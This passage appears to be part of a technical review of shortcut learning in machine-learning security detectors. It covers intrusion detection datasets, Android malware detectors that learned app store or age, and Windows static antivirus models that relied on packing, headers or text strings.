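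More serious detectors had the same weakness. LERAD, Mahoney and Chan's system for learning rules about connections, found 87 attacks in the simulated data and 30 in the mixed data. The researchers also judged whether each detection made sense given how the attack works. By their criteria, which they call somewhat subjective, the share of legitimate detections rose from 56% in the simulated data to 83% in the mixed data. Mixing in real traffic did not completely fix the problem. That traffic came from a single server with no telnet and very little FTP (older protocols for remote login and file transfer), so they could not use it to check whether the simulated telnet and FTP traffic was realistic.

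### Heartbleed connections that stayed open

CIC-IDS-2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, is a later and very popular staged dataset. It contains harmless traffic and 13 kinds of attack, with 78 ready-made features for each flow, such as duration and average time between packets. Several teams have reported average precision and recall above 99% for every class.

Jacobs and colleagues reproduced those results with a random forest and examined it with Trustee, their tool for imitating a detector with a readable decision tree. One of the attacks was Heartbleed, which exploits a flaw in how some servers handle encrypted connections. The attacker sends a short message with a false length, and the server replies with that many bytes, filling the gap with whatever is in its memory. The dataset has very few Heartbleed examples. The quarter of the data that the team set aside for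 testing contained three Heartbleed flows and 680,000 flows from a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) flood. To balance the training data, the team resampled the rare classes, which duplicated existing examples without adding variety.

The full tree had 899 nodes. The pruned version first checks whether the largest packet from the server exceeded about 12,000 bytes, which picks out every Heartbleed flow. This is a reasonable test, since the attack steals data through an oversized reply. But when the team removed that feature, the total time between the server's packets separated Heartbleed from the rest almost perfectly. The recordings showed that the attack connections had stayed open from one malicious message to the next, which raised the values of both features.

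Jacobs and colleagues then generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the tool that the dataset's makers had used, but closed each connection once the server had leaked its data. The random forest detected none of them, so its precision and recall on Heartbleed fell from 1.0 to 0.

The new attacks still produced large replies, so the first test in the pruned tree would have caught them. The forest evidently needed the long connection times, or something correlated with them. As with the VPN network, Trustee's tree closely matched the detector on the recorded data, with a fidelity of 0.99, but did not fully explain how the detector worked.

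### The TTL field again

nPrintML, a second detector trained on CIC-IDS-2017, treats every header bit in a flow's first five packets as a separate feature, 4,480 in all. It reached an F1 of 0.999, but according to Jacobs and colleagues, its most important features were bits of the TTL field, a problem similar to the one Mahoney and Chan found.

All the attacks in the dataset came from outside the recorded network, and all the harmless traffic came from inside. Most attacks came from a machine running Kali Linux, which starts the TTL at 64, and the DDoS flood came from Windows 8.1, which starts it at 128. A single router on the way lowers 64 (01000000 in binary) to 63 (00111111), and 128 (10000000) to 127 (01111111). The third bit from the left is therefore 0 for a packet that has crossed no router and 1 for a packet that has crossed one, whichever system sent it. The second bit separates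 the flood from the other attacks.

Removing the TTL bits did not fix the model. The team removed them and other prominent features step by step, retraining each time, and the F1 was still 0.990 when only bits from the TCP options field were left.

Jacobs and colleagues also ran the original model on about 12 hours of traffic from a university campus. It missed all 1,344 denial-of-service flows and 86% of the port scans, in which an attacker tries many ports to see which services respond. Most port scans in the training data consisted of a single packet, so the model had learned to look for flows without a second packet. Most of the campus scans had a second packet. The test is limited because its labels came from the alerts of another detector, Suricata, and because the team had not expected the model to work on a different network.

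The labels in CIC-IDS-2017 have problems too. Engelen and colleagues audited the dataset in 2021, and Liu and colleagues audited it and its 2018 successor in 2022. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) reports that these audits found systematic errors in how the datasets were built, and labels that depended on the attacker's address and the time of recording. Under such a labelling rule, a harmless connection from the attacking machine during an attack also counts as an attack. A detector that receives addresses and times as features can score highly by learning the labelling rule.

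### What the port number alone can do

Most researchers know to delete addresses before training, but many keep the destination port, the number that identifies which service a connection is for, such as 80 for a website or 22 for a remote login. *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion* (D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues, 2022) lists 29 published articles, some with more than 100 citations, that kept the port or similar fields. The list is not a survey, so it does not show how common the practice is.

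To measure the effect, D'hooge and colleagues ran a single-feature test. They trained a small random forest on the destination port alone, or on the service name if a dataset had no port. They balanced the classes, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CIDDS-002 | 96.3% | 93.7% |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 91.8% | 99.1% |
| CIC-DDoS2019 | 91.7% | 92.5% |
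| NSL-KDD, random split | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 75.7% | 82.3% |
| CIC-DoS2017 | 71.6% | 100% |
| CIDDS-001 | 71.2% | 81.4% |
| CTU-13 | 70.6% | 90.0% |
| ISCX-IDS2012 | 66.3% | 34.0% |

D'hooge and colleagues give the range as 70% to 100%, although their figure for the whole of ISCX-IDS2012 is below 70%. For some individual types of attack, such as password guessing in the 2012 data, the port alone was enough to reach 100%.

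The scores depend on how much the attacks and the simulated users overlap in the ports they use. The only attacks in CIDDS-002 are port scans, which spread over many ports, while its simulated users keep to a few services. CIC-DoS2017 is harder because its attacks target web servers, which the simulated users also visit. The model cannot separate the two by port, so it flags all the web traffic, catching every attack but also raising many false alarms.

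A model that uses only the port would be useless in a security operations centre. On CIC-IDS-2017 it flags about 15% of harmless flows, and at a realistic base rate those false alarms would far outnumber the real attacks. The test shows how much of a published score a complex model could get from the port, but not whether any particular model does so. Jacobs and colleagues provide some direct evidence that one does on CIC-IDS-2017. The decision tree they extracted from their random forest identifies two password-guessing attacks by checking for ports 21 and 22.

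### Kitsune and a packet count

Kitsune is an anomaly detector for small networks. It computes 115 statistics for each packet and passes them to 12 small neural networks called autoencoders, which have learned to compress and reconstruct normal traffic. A final autoencoder combines their reconstruction errors into one score, which is higher for more unusual packets.

Kitsune's developers tested it on a recording of Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices such as cameras and uses them to attack others. The recording covers about two hours on a Wi-Fi network with three PCs and nine such devices. Arp and colleagues plotted the number of packets over time and saw a sharp change after 74 minutes, when the attack begins. All harmless activity also seems to stop then, although the devices are still on the network. Arp and colleagues suspect that somebody merged separate recordings.

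They then compared Kitsune with the boxplot method, a textbook way to find outliers. It counts the packets in a sliding window of ten seconds and uses no other information. The thresholds come from the quartiles $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ of these counts in clean traffic, the values below which a quarter and three quarters of the counts lie:

$$\tau_{\text{low}} = Q_1 - 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1), \qquad \tau_{\text{high}} = Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

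For example, if the quartiles were 100 and 140 packets, the method would accept any window with 40 to 200 packets and mark the packets in all other windows as malicious.

| Detector | Area under the ROC curve | Recall at a false-positive rate of 0.001 | Recall with no false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.968 | 0.882 | 0.873 |
| Packet count | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

Arp and colleagues conclude that the attack in this recording is so conspicuous that a good score on it cannot justify a complicated detector. They caution that a packet count would not necessarily detect Mirai in the wild, where the attack would probably be a tiny part of the traffic. Kitsune may still be able to detect other attacks.

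The comparison also does not show what Kitsune itself responds to, which Jacobs and colleagues investigated. Trustee's tree for Kitsune relied mainly on the number of recent packets from the same device. The team then changed the recording so that infected devices sent the same requests in the same order but more slowly, with limits drawn from ranges between 10 and 90 packets per second. As the volume fell, Kitsune's anomaly scores fell into the range for harmless traffic. Some harmless packets now received unusually high scores, perhaps because Kitsune's statistics mix attack packets with the harmless ones around them. Jacobs and colleagues caution, much as Arp and colleagues do, that Kitsune may still work for other attacks if its training data is representative.

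### A dataset from 2026

Newer datasets still have the problem, at least if CyberFlowIoT-GICAP is typical. This 2026 collection of Internet-of-Things traffic contains 3.6 million flows, about a fifth of them attacks of seven types. Roy and Minu audited it and found that 99.5% of the attack flows came from a single machine, excluding one type of attack that by its nature involves many devices. Each type of attack also took place in a separate range of dates.

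Roy and Minu trained four kinds of model on four sets of features. The full set has 75 features, including addresses and ports but not the time of recording. The second set leaves out the addresses. The third keeps only what they call behaviour, such as packet sizes, flow durations and the time between packets. The fourth adds the date and time to the third. They kept the flows from each capture file together, in either the training set or the test set, and repeated everything with three random splits. The table gives the average macro F1 in per cent.

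| Model | All 75 features | Without machine addresses | Behaviour only | Behaviour, date and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 88.4 | 88.1 | 92.6 | 99.3 |
| Random forest | 89.1 | 89.1 | 92.6 | 97.4 |
| Neural network | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.6 | 84.1 |
| Linear model | 89.9 | 89.3 | 90.6 | 90.6 |

The last column has the clearest result. A decision tree can test whether a flow falls between two dates, so it can learn when each attack took place. The linear model cannot express such a rule and did not improve. The effect was greatest for ARP spoofing, in which an attacker on the local network secretly relays other machines' traffic. LightGBM detected 35.7% of these flows from behaviour alone and 99.5% when it also had the date and time.

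Putting each capture file entirely in either the training set or the test set did not expose this shortcut, because all the captures of one attack come from the same period. With dates and times included, LightGBM scored 99.3 on that split and 99.6 on an ordinary random split.

Other findings in the audit are less certain. Roy and Minu conclude that models generalise better from behaviour alone than from all 75 features, but the gain is at most four points, and scores typically varied by six to eight points across the three splits. An ordinary random split did inflate recall by up to 14 points, as they report, but precision fell, and the macro F1 for behaviour alone was four points lower.

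Removing the machine addresses barely changed the overall scores, even though one machine had sent nearly all the attacks. But the overall score can hide a failure on a rare attack such as DNS beaconing, in which an infected device contacts its controller through what look like ordinary website-name lookups. Three of the four models detected 27.8% of these flows when given all the features, and no model detected any from behaviour alone. Roy and Minu say that the models had memorised the attacker's address. They do not report recall on these flows for the feature set without addresses, so the ports or other fields could also be responsible.

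The three more complex models found at least 99.8% of the denial-of-service attacks, network scans and database attacks from behaviour alone. Roy and Minu take this as evidence of genuine attack signatures. However, the test attacks came from the same laboratory as the training attacks, and mostly from the same machine. The connection times that revealed Heartbleed in CIC-IDS-2017 were also behaviour in this sense. Roy and Minu acknowledge that they have not tested whether their results hold on other networks.

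### When port and volume are fair evidence

Researchers who keep the destination port as a feature usually argue that some attacks target particular services. D'hooge and colleagues grant that this has some merit in theory, but they see a paradox for dataset makers. The port carries no information if harmless and malicious traffic are equally common on every port, and it becomes a shortcut if they are not. They therefore want dataset makers to leave it out.

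An operator who trains a detector on its own network can have good reason to use the destination port. If a company's printers never receive remote logins, a login attempt on one of them deserves an alert, and the port reveals the attempt. The DARPA data offers some support for this. When Mahoney and Chan mixed in real traffic, LERAD lost every detection that had depended on the source address but kept 11 of the 14 that had depended on the destination port. They counted all of these as legitimate, but noted that the case is debatable when an attack uses only one port. The port is a fair signal if the services in the training data are the ones the network runs, but staged datasets with a handful of simulated services rarely meet that condition.

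A denial-of-service flood overwhelms its target with traffic, so a detector that responds to traffic volume is responding to the attack itself. On a network of cameras and sensors with steady traffic, a packet count also needs little enough computation to run on the devices themselves. But an infected device that scans its neighbours slowly does not stand out by volume, so a packet count cannot be relied on to find it. Neither could Kitsune in the tests by Jacobs and colleagues.

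## Android malware detectors that learned where and when an app was published

Researchers who study malicious Android apps do not have to stage attacks, because millions of real apps, harmless and malicious, are available with dates and antivirus verdicts. But the harmless and malicious apps in a dataset often come from different app stores or different years, so a detector can score well by telling the stores or years apart.

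### How antivirus verdicts change the mix of stores

Most researchers get their apps from AndroZoo, an archive at the University of Luxembourg. It collects apps from Google Play, from Chinese stores such as Anzhi and AppChina, and from malware collections such as VirusShare. For each app, it records how many of VirusTotal's antivirus products flagged it. Researchers usually treat an app with no detections as harmless and an app above a threshold, such as 4, 10 or 15 detections, as malware. They discard the apps in between.

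This procedure unintentionally changes the mix of stores. Arp and colleagues calculated that an app picked at random from AndroZoo has about an 80% chance of coming from Google Play, while one picked from those with at least ten detections has a 70% chance of coming from a Chinese store. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) lists the sources for AndroZoo and for two well-known datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent. An app can be in more than one source.

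| Collection | Harmless apps on Google Play | Malware on Google Play | Largest other source of malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo | 94.9% | 29.5% | Anzhi, 29.3% |
| APIGraph | 99.99% | 10.1% | VirusShare, 81.9% |
| Transcendent | 95.3% | 49.3% | Anzhi, 37.6% |

### The same harmless apps with two sets of malware

To measure the effect, Arp and colleagues built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from Anzhi and AppChina to one and 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play to the other. At least ten antivirus products had flagged each malicious app. The team then trained a linear model, which adds up a weight for each feature, on two published sets of features. DREBIN lists the permissions, system functions and web addresses in an app, and OPSEQS uses short sequences of instructions from the app's code.

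| Measure | DREBIN, Chinese malware | DREBIN, Google Play malware | OPSEQS, Chinese malware | OPSEQS, Google Play malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.964 | 0.846 | 0.883 | 0.734 |
| Precision | 0.968 | 0.930 | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.948 |

With DREBIN features, the share of malware the detector missed rose from 3.6% to 15.4%, but accuracy changed little because ten of every eleven apps were harmless.

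The lower recall does not prove that the model learned a shortcut, because malware that got into Google Play had to pass Google's checks and may be harder to recognise. The model's weights are more direct evidence of a shortcut. The address play.google.com was among the five strongest signs of a harmless app, presumably because apps in that store often link to their own page there. Arp and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to tell where the apps came from.

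Chow and colleagues reversed the link between store and label. They collected 15,000 harmless and 15,000 malicious apps from Google Play, and the same numbers from all other sources combined. They trained five detectors on different combinations of these apps. The table gives the F1 scores for DREBIN and for HCC, a neural network that also learns from the names of malware families.

| Training data | Test data | DREBIN | HCC |
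|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes from Google Play | Both from Google Play | 0.776 | 0.813 |
| Both classes from Google Play | Both from other sources | 0.265 | 0.261 |
| Both classes from other sources | Both from Google Play | 0.415 | 0.348 |
| One class from Google Play, the other from elsewhere | Same arrangement | 0.899 | 0.936 |
| One class from Google Play, the other from elsewhere | Sources swapped | 0.082 | 0.076 |

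Both detectors scored best when an app's source revealed its label. After the swap, they scored worse than a detector that flags every app, which would score 0.18 even if only a tenth of the test apps were malware. Training on the opposite arrangement led to a similar drop, from 0.829 to 0.142 for DREBIN.

The shortcut does not explain the whole fall, because the detectors also transferred badly in the tests in the second and third rows. In those tests, both classes in the training data came from the same side, so the source could not reveal the label. Apps from different stores differ in many ways, which may explain the poor transfer. The further drop to about 0.08 is better evidence of a shortcut, because those detectors were trained on apps from both sides, but with source and label paired the opposite way from the test.

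### Three rules for a realistic test

The age of an app can mislead a detector in the same way as its store. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set out three rules for testing malware detectors:

1. Every app in the training set must be older than every app in the test set. A random split breaks this rule, and the detector then trains on later variants of the malware it has to find.
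2. The harmless and malicious apps must come from the same period. Otherwise the detector may learn which version of Android an app was written for.
3. The test set must contain a realistic share of malware. For Android, the estimates they found range from 6% to 18.8%, and they settled on 10%.

They also proposed a measure of performance over time, the area under time (AUT). The tester divides the test period into $N$ slots, usually months, and calculates a score for each one, such as F1. Call these scores $s_1$ to $s_N$. AUT averages each pair of neighbouring scores and then takes the mean of those averages, so the first and last scores count half as much as the others:

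$$\text{AUT} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_{N-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}s_N}{N-1}$$

Suppose a detector has monthly F1 scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.80, 0.65 and 0.55, so its AUT is 2.00 / 3, or about 0.67. A second detector that scores 0.70 every month has a higher AUT, 0.70, although it was much worse in the first month. Reversing the order of the scores does not change AUT, so a detector that improved from 0.50 to 0.90 through the same four scores would also get 0.67.

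Pendlebury and colleagues tested the rules on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. They compared the original DREBIN detector with MaMaDroid, a detector based on which system functions call one another. Both had done very well in their original papers. The table gives their F1 scores when the training and test sets contain the same share of malware.

| How the test treats time | DREBIN, 10% malware | MaMaDroid, 10% malware | DREBIN, 90% malware | MaMaDroid, 90% malware |
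|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Classes from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Only the bottom row of the 10% columns follows all three rules. The 90% columns show almost none of the decline because, when 90% of the test apps are malware, even a detector that flags everything has a precision of 0.90, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95. MaMaDroid's published F1 of up to 0.99 came from a test with 86% malware.

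Over the two test years, the AUT was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network trained on DREBIN's features. With a random split, DREBIN and the neural network would have looked about equally good. DREBIN missed 3,851 malicious apps and raised 965 false alarms.

### Models that learned the age of an app

Pendlebury and colleagues suspected that detectors were learning the age of apps but did not look inside the models to check. Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2022) used attribution methods to do this in *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection*. They had reviewed 30 papers and found that 29 lacked a realistic experimental design. Six papers reported high scores using older malware and newer harmless apps. One of them combined malware from 2010 to 2016 with harmless apps from 2019. This age gap arises easily because researchers reuse old malware collections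 but download recent apps from Google Play.

Liu and colleagues trained DREBIN on apps from five combinations of periods between 2010 and 2020, always with equal numbers of harmless and malicious apps.

| Malware from | Harmless apps from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2020 | 2010–2020 | 92.4% |
| 2018–2020 | 2018–2020 | 92.6% |
| 2010–2012 | 2010–2012 | 95.4% |
| 2018–2020 | 2010–2012 | 99.1% |
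| 2010–2012 | 2018–2020 | 99.3% |

They then checked which features had contributed most to the decisions and compared them with Android's documentation, which records when Google added or withdrew a function. One was a component, dating from 2013, for showing Google's advertisements. The model treated this component as a strong sign of a harmless app when the harmless apps were newer, and as a sign of malware when the malware was newer.

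The explanations alone leave some doubt about whether the detector relied on an app's age. When the malware and the harmless apps covered the same eleven years, functions that Google has since withdrawn or discouraged still ranked among the ten most important features for 83% of the malware and 37% of the harmless apps. Some of these functions may be fair evidence of malware. One reads a phone's unique identifier, which an attacker could use to track victims.

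The model trained on old malware and new harmless apps scored 99.3% on apps with the same arrangement, but 14.2% on new malware and old harmless apps. The model trained on the reverse arrangement fell from 99.1% to 9.7% when the ages were swapped. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the models were applying a rule about age that was usually wrong after the swap, rather than just failing to recognise unfamiliar apps.

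Using fewer features did not prevent the problem. XMal, a neural network with only 154 features, still reached 98.2% when the malware was old and the harmless apps were new. Liu and colleagues conclude that feature selection cannot remove this bias, because too many features reflect an app's age.

### Telling a shortcut from honest decay

A detector can also get worse with age without having learned a shortcut. It may have learned real signs of malicious behaviour that attackers later stopped using. *HYDRA* (2026) emphasises that attackers make this change deliberately, disguising or repackaging their code to get past existing detectors. Harmless apps also change as developers add features. Researchers call all such changes concept drift, though *ADAPT* (2025) reserves "real concept drift" for a change in the relationship between features and labels.

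A test that only orders apps by date cannot distinguish ordinary decay in a detector's performance from the effect of a shortcut. If a detector has learned from old malware and new harmless apps that outdated functions indicate malware, it will miss new malware, which uses current functions, and its falling scores will look like ordinary decay.

A detector that relies on a store-based shortcut can also be mistaken for one that resists drift, because the shortcut keeps working as long as the test apps come from the same stores. This may have happened with APIGraph. It covers the same years as Transcendent, and both follow the TESSERACT rules, yet Chow and colleagues found that all five detectors scored higher on APIGraph. The nearly complete separation of sources in APIGraph could explain the higher scores, but its malware may also have changed less. New malware families steadily replaced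 old ones in Transcendent but not in APIGraph. APIGraph's stricter antivirus threshold does not seem to be the reason, since HCC's AUT hardly changed when Chow and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with a threshold of 4 detections instead of 15.

To tell a shortcut from decay, a tester has to vary one thing at a time. If the apps are equally old and the score drops when the source of one class changes, time cannot be the cause. If both classes come from the same store and months, and the score drops only on apps from later months, decay is the more likely explanation. The clearest sign of a shortcut is a score far below chance after the tester swaps the sources or periods of the two classes, because it means the detector's rule now gives mostly wrong labels.

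Retraining is less useful as a test, because a detector retrained on data collected in the same way learns the same shortcut again. It does help against decay. In the TESSERACT experiments, retraining DREBIN every month on all the new apps raised its AUT from 0.58 to 0.82. Labelling only the 1% of apps with the least certain predictions raised it to 0.71.

Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, labelling the 709 apps in the 1% option would take nine days, and labelling all 71,988 would take about 900 days, longer than the two years the apps cover. *DRMD* (2025) cites an upper estimate of 10,000 apps submitted to Google Play every day.

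### Drift in apps up to 2025

In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) built a much larger dataset of just over a million AndroZoo apps from 2013 to 2025 (without 2015) to study drift. They trained four kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The table shows the results for LightGBM, which had the best F1 on the early apps.

| Test apps from | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
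|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The detector failed mainly by missing malware, as DREBIN did in the TESSERACT experiments. False alarms stayed rare, which Haque and colleagues attribute to harmless apps behaving more consistently over the years.

Scores dropped sharply from 2016 to 2017, recovered somewhat between 2019 and 2022, and dropped again from 2023 to 2024. *CITADEL* (2025) notes that malware drift is often abrupt and unpredictable, which fits this pattern, but part of the pattern may come from the dataset. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of harmless and malicious apps but could not find enough malware for 2017, 2023, 2024 and 2025, which lowers F1 for those years even if the detector is no worse. The share of malware missed does not depend on this balance, so the overall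 decline is real.

They also balanced the data by class and month but do not mention matching it by store. Since AndroZoo's malware comes mostly from outside Google Play, the results could reflect changes in the mix of stores as well as changes in the malware.

A detector can also score well on a single split by date through luck. Chow and colleagues trained detectors on one year of the Transcendent dataset and tested them on the next. DREBIN's AUT ranged from 0.63 to 0.80, depending on the year. MalScan, which analyses an app's network of function calls, beat DREBIN when trained on 2017 but did clearly worse when trained on any of the other three years. Chow and colleagues therefore recommend averaging over several splits and reporting the spread.

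The dates are also uncertain. Pendlebury and colleagues sorted apps by the date stored in the code file, after checking that date against VirusTotal's records for about 25,000 of them. Chow and colleagues object that attackers can easily change this date and that Android's development tools released after 2016 remove it by default. Their industry partners also confirmed that old malware reappears years later, and sorting by creation date places it in the wrong year. Chow and colleagues recommend using the date an app was uploaded to the store.

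### When the store is a fair clue

An app's origin is evidence of its risk, so it is sensible for phone owners to avoid unfamiliar stores. In AndroZoo, 70.5% of the malware but only 5.1% of the harmless apps are absent from Google Play. If a tenth of all apps are malware, a rule that flags every app not found on Google Play has a precision of 61% and an F1 of 0.65. DREBIN's F1 was 0.58 in the realistic TESSERACT test, though on different apps.

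Whether a detector should use this clue depends on its stated purpose. A security product on a phone may reasonably warn about apps from certain stores, but it can look up where an app came from, so it does not need a model that guesses the store from traces in the code. Attackers can also fake those traces, for example by adding a link to play.google.com to any app.

A team that screens new apps for Google Play can't use the store as a clue, because every app it examines is headed for the same one. For that team, the relevant recall for DREBIN's features is 0.846, not 0.964. A detector that has to work across several stores needs a separate result for each one. Chow and colleagues recommend this, and also recommend drawing harmless and malicious apps from the same stores in the same proportions. They found that 95% of the Android datasets they surveyed went against at least three of their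 recommendations.

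## Antivirus models that relied on packing, file headers and text strings

An antivirus product for Windows tries to judge whether a program is malicious before the user runs it. One way is static analysis, which examines the file without executing it. A static detector can read the raw bytes, the headers Windows uses to load the program, the list of system functions the program imports, and any readable text, such as error messages and web addresses. Another way is to run the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and watch what it does. This shows the program's behaviour more clearly, but it takes a lot of computing power, and some malware checks for a sandbox and does nothing harmful inside one.

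A static detector has no access to the behaviour that makes a program malicious. It can use only properties that accompany this behaviour in the training data, and many of these reflect how someone built or packed the file.

### Programs that hide their own code

A packer compresses or encrypts a program's code and adds a small routine that restores the code in memory when the program starts. Malware authors use packers to hide from antivirus products, but software companies also use them to protect their intellectual property and prevent licence abuse. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) examined three years of files from an antivirus vendor's customers and found packing in about 75% of the malicious files and up to 50% of the harmless ones.

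At those rates, packing is weak evidence of malware. If one program in ten is malicious, learning that a program is packed raises the probability that it is malware from 10% to about 14%. But *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) warns that a model can easily learn the rule "packing = malicious" when most of the packed programs in its training data are malware.

To find out whether detectors learn this rule, Aghakhani and colleagues needed programs whose label and packing status they knew. Their "wild" dataset contains programs in circulation in 2017, taken from the vendor and from EMBER, a public benchmark. They kept a program only if the available sources agreed on its label. These sources were the vendor's sandbox, a majority vote of seven leading antivirus products and, for EMBER files, the benchmark's own label. To identify packing, they ran the programs in two tools that detect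 unpacking in memory, and also searched for traces of known packers.

After further cleaning, the researchers had 4,396 unpacked harmless programs, 12,647 packed harmless programs and 33,681 packed malicious ones. They left out the malware that their tools had labelled as unpacked, because their experiments did not need unpacked malware. Some of it was probably packed, since they checked 20 of these files by hand and found an unpacking routine in 18.

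The "lab" dataset contained 341,444 files, made by running the same programs through nine commercial or free packers and one that the researchers built. Every packer processed both harmless and malicious programs, so the packer used on a file no longer necessarily indicated whether the file was malicious.

### Training with and without packed harmless programs

The team tried several kinds of model but reported results for random forests, which did best in most experiments. They first trained one on unpacked harmless programs and packed malware from the wild dataset. On new programs of the same two kinds, it flagged 2.6% of the harmless ones and missed 3.8% of the malware. It flagged 23.4% of packed harmless programs. When the packed programs came from the lab dataset instead, a model trained the same way flagged 99.8% of the harmless ones.

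In another experiment, the team trained the model on harmless programs packed with four of the packers and malicious programs packed with the other five. They then swapped the two groups of packers for the test. Accuracy fell to between 0.01% and 12.6%, depending on how the team had divided the packers. This is far below chance, so the model must have learned to recognise the packers, much as the Android detectors had learned to recognise app stores.

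Adding harmless programs from the same packers to the training data helped a great deal. A model trained only on packed programs flagged 16.0% of the packed harmless programs in the lab dataset and missed 11.2% of the malware. Those error rates are too high for a product, but they contradict the common assumption that packing leaves a static detector with no useful information.

The improvement did not always carry over to unfamiliar packers. The team left one packer at a time out of training and tested the model on it. They then took a model trained on the lab dataset and tested it on packed programs from the wild.

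| Training data | Test data | Harmless programs flagged | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other eight packers | Themida | 6.2% | 3.3% |
| The other eight packers | tElock | 43.7% | 2.0% |
| The other eight packers | PECompact | 47.5% | 2.1% |
| The other eight packers | kkrunchy | 83.1% | 2.5% |
| Lab dataset | Packed programs from the wild | 7.3% | 41.8% |

The false-positive rate was between 5% and 17% for the five packers not in the table. The last row matters most in practice because malware authors often write their own packers.

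These results depend on what each packer leaves intact. Byte sequences from the header of a .CAB file, a Windows archive format, stored inside the program were among the most important features. In the lab dataset they occur in 28,765 harmless files and only 2,428 malicious ones, but containing an archive does not make a program safe. The model also relied on version information that most packers keep and kkrunchy removes, which helps to explain its failure on kkrunchy. The size of the program's initialised data was also useful, but its meaning changed with the packer, since malicious programs had more of this data than harmless ones with five packers and less with three.

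In a control experiment, the team packed programs with its own packer, which encrypts the entire original program. A model trained and tested on the packed files still reached 72.7% accuracy, mostly from file size and entropy, a measure of randomness. The harmless programs in the collection happened to be larger. When the team removed those two features and reselected from the remaining ones on balanced data, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing.

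*Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) says that common packers leave parts of the file untouched, so they have a limited effect on static classifiers. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) says the effect is limited only if the packers are not too novel and the training data reflects which ones are in use.

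### Six commercial engines

In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues tested six commercial detectors through VirusTotal. They chose detectors that, according to VirusTotal or the vendor, use machine learning on static features alone. For each packer, they submitted 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious programs. The table shows the results for Themida, a packer that legitimate software companies use.

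| Engine | Harmless programs flagged | Malicious programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.2% | 78.4% |
| 2 | 70.2% | 69.6% |
| 3 | 77.0% | 76.1% |
| 4 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 5 | 67.5% | 66.1% |
| 6 | 86.2% | 85.7% |

The other packers gave similar results. The two rates differed by less than two percentage points in all 60 combinations of engine and packer. For these files, an alert was almost useless for telling whether the program was malicious. A tester who submitted only the malware would have reported a recall of 66% to 86% and missed the problem.

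Aghakhani and colleagues conclude that the engines detect packing instead of malice. The equal rates show that the engines did not separate malicious programs from harmless ones, but not which property triggered the alerts. In their closing section, the researchers say only that the false positives are "possibly" due to the limitations they had studied. About three quarters of the harmless programs were already packed before the team packed them again, and double packing may look suspicious in itself. It cannot be the whole explanation, because at least five of the six engines also flagged 553 of the 613 system programs that the team took from a fresh copy of Windows 10 and packed with Themida.

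The engines, or at least antivirus products more widely, also did not flag every packed program in circulation. Most of the seven products that helped to label the wild dataset had not flagged its 12,647 packed harmless programs.

False alarms of this kind can spread to other detectors. Researchers commonly take their labels from VirusTotal, so a packed harmless program that many antivirus products flag may enter the next training set as malware. A model trained on that set would learn the error, and testing would not reveal it because the test labels contain the same error.

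### A neural network that relied on headers

MalConv, a neural network for detecting Windows malware, reads up to 2 MB of a program's raw bytes and learns which patterns matter, without hand-picked features. In *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019), Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues examined a public version that reads 1 MB. They used an attribution method to score each byte's contribution to a verdict, then added up the scores for each part of the file.

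The headers influenced the network more than the sections that hold the program's code and data. The code section still had a large influence in Demetrio and colleagues' results, so their abstract overstates the finding when it says the network learned nothing meaningful from the code and data sections.

A detector can reasonably make some use of file headers, since they describe a program's size and structure. The weight MalConv gave to the DOS header, a leftover from an older operating system, is harder to justify. Modern Windows uses only two of the header's values, and the remaining bytes are normally the same in every program.

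Attribution scores alone cannot show that MalConv used the DOS header bytes to separate malware from harmless programs. Demetrio and colleagues measured contributions against an empty file, so a byte that every program shares can score highly just because the empty file lacks it. However, their intervention test confirmed that MalConv's verdicts can depend on the header.

### Cylance and the video game

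CylancePROTECT was a commercial antivirus product that relied heavily on machine learning. Its maker claimed that the product could detect malicious files two years before anyone created them. In July 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber reported that the product's model was biased towards a popular video game, which the firm did not name. The model gave text strings from the game so much weight as signs of a harmless file that they could outweigh a file's malicious content.

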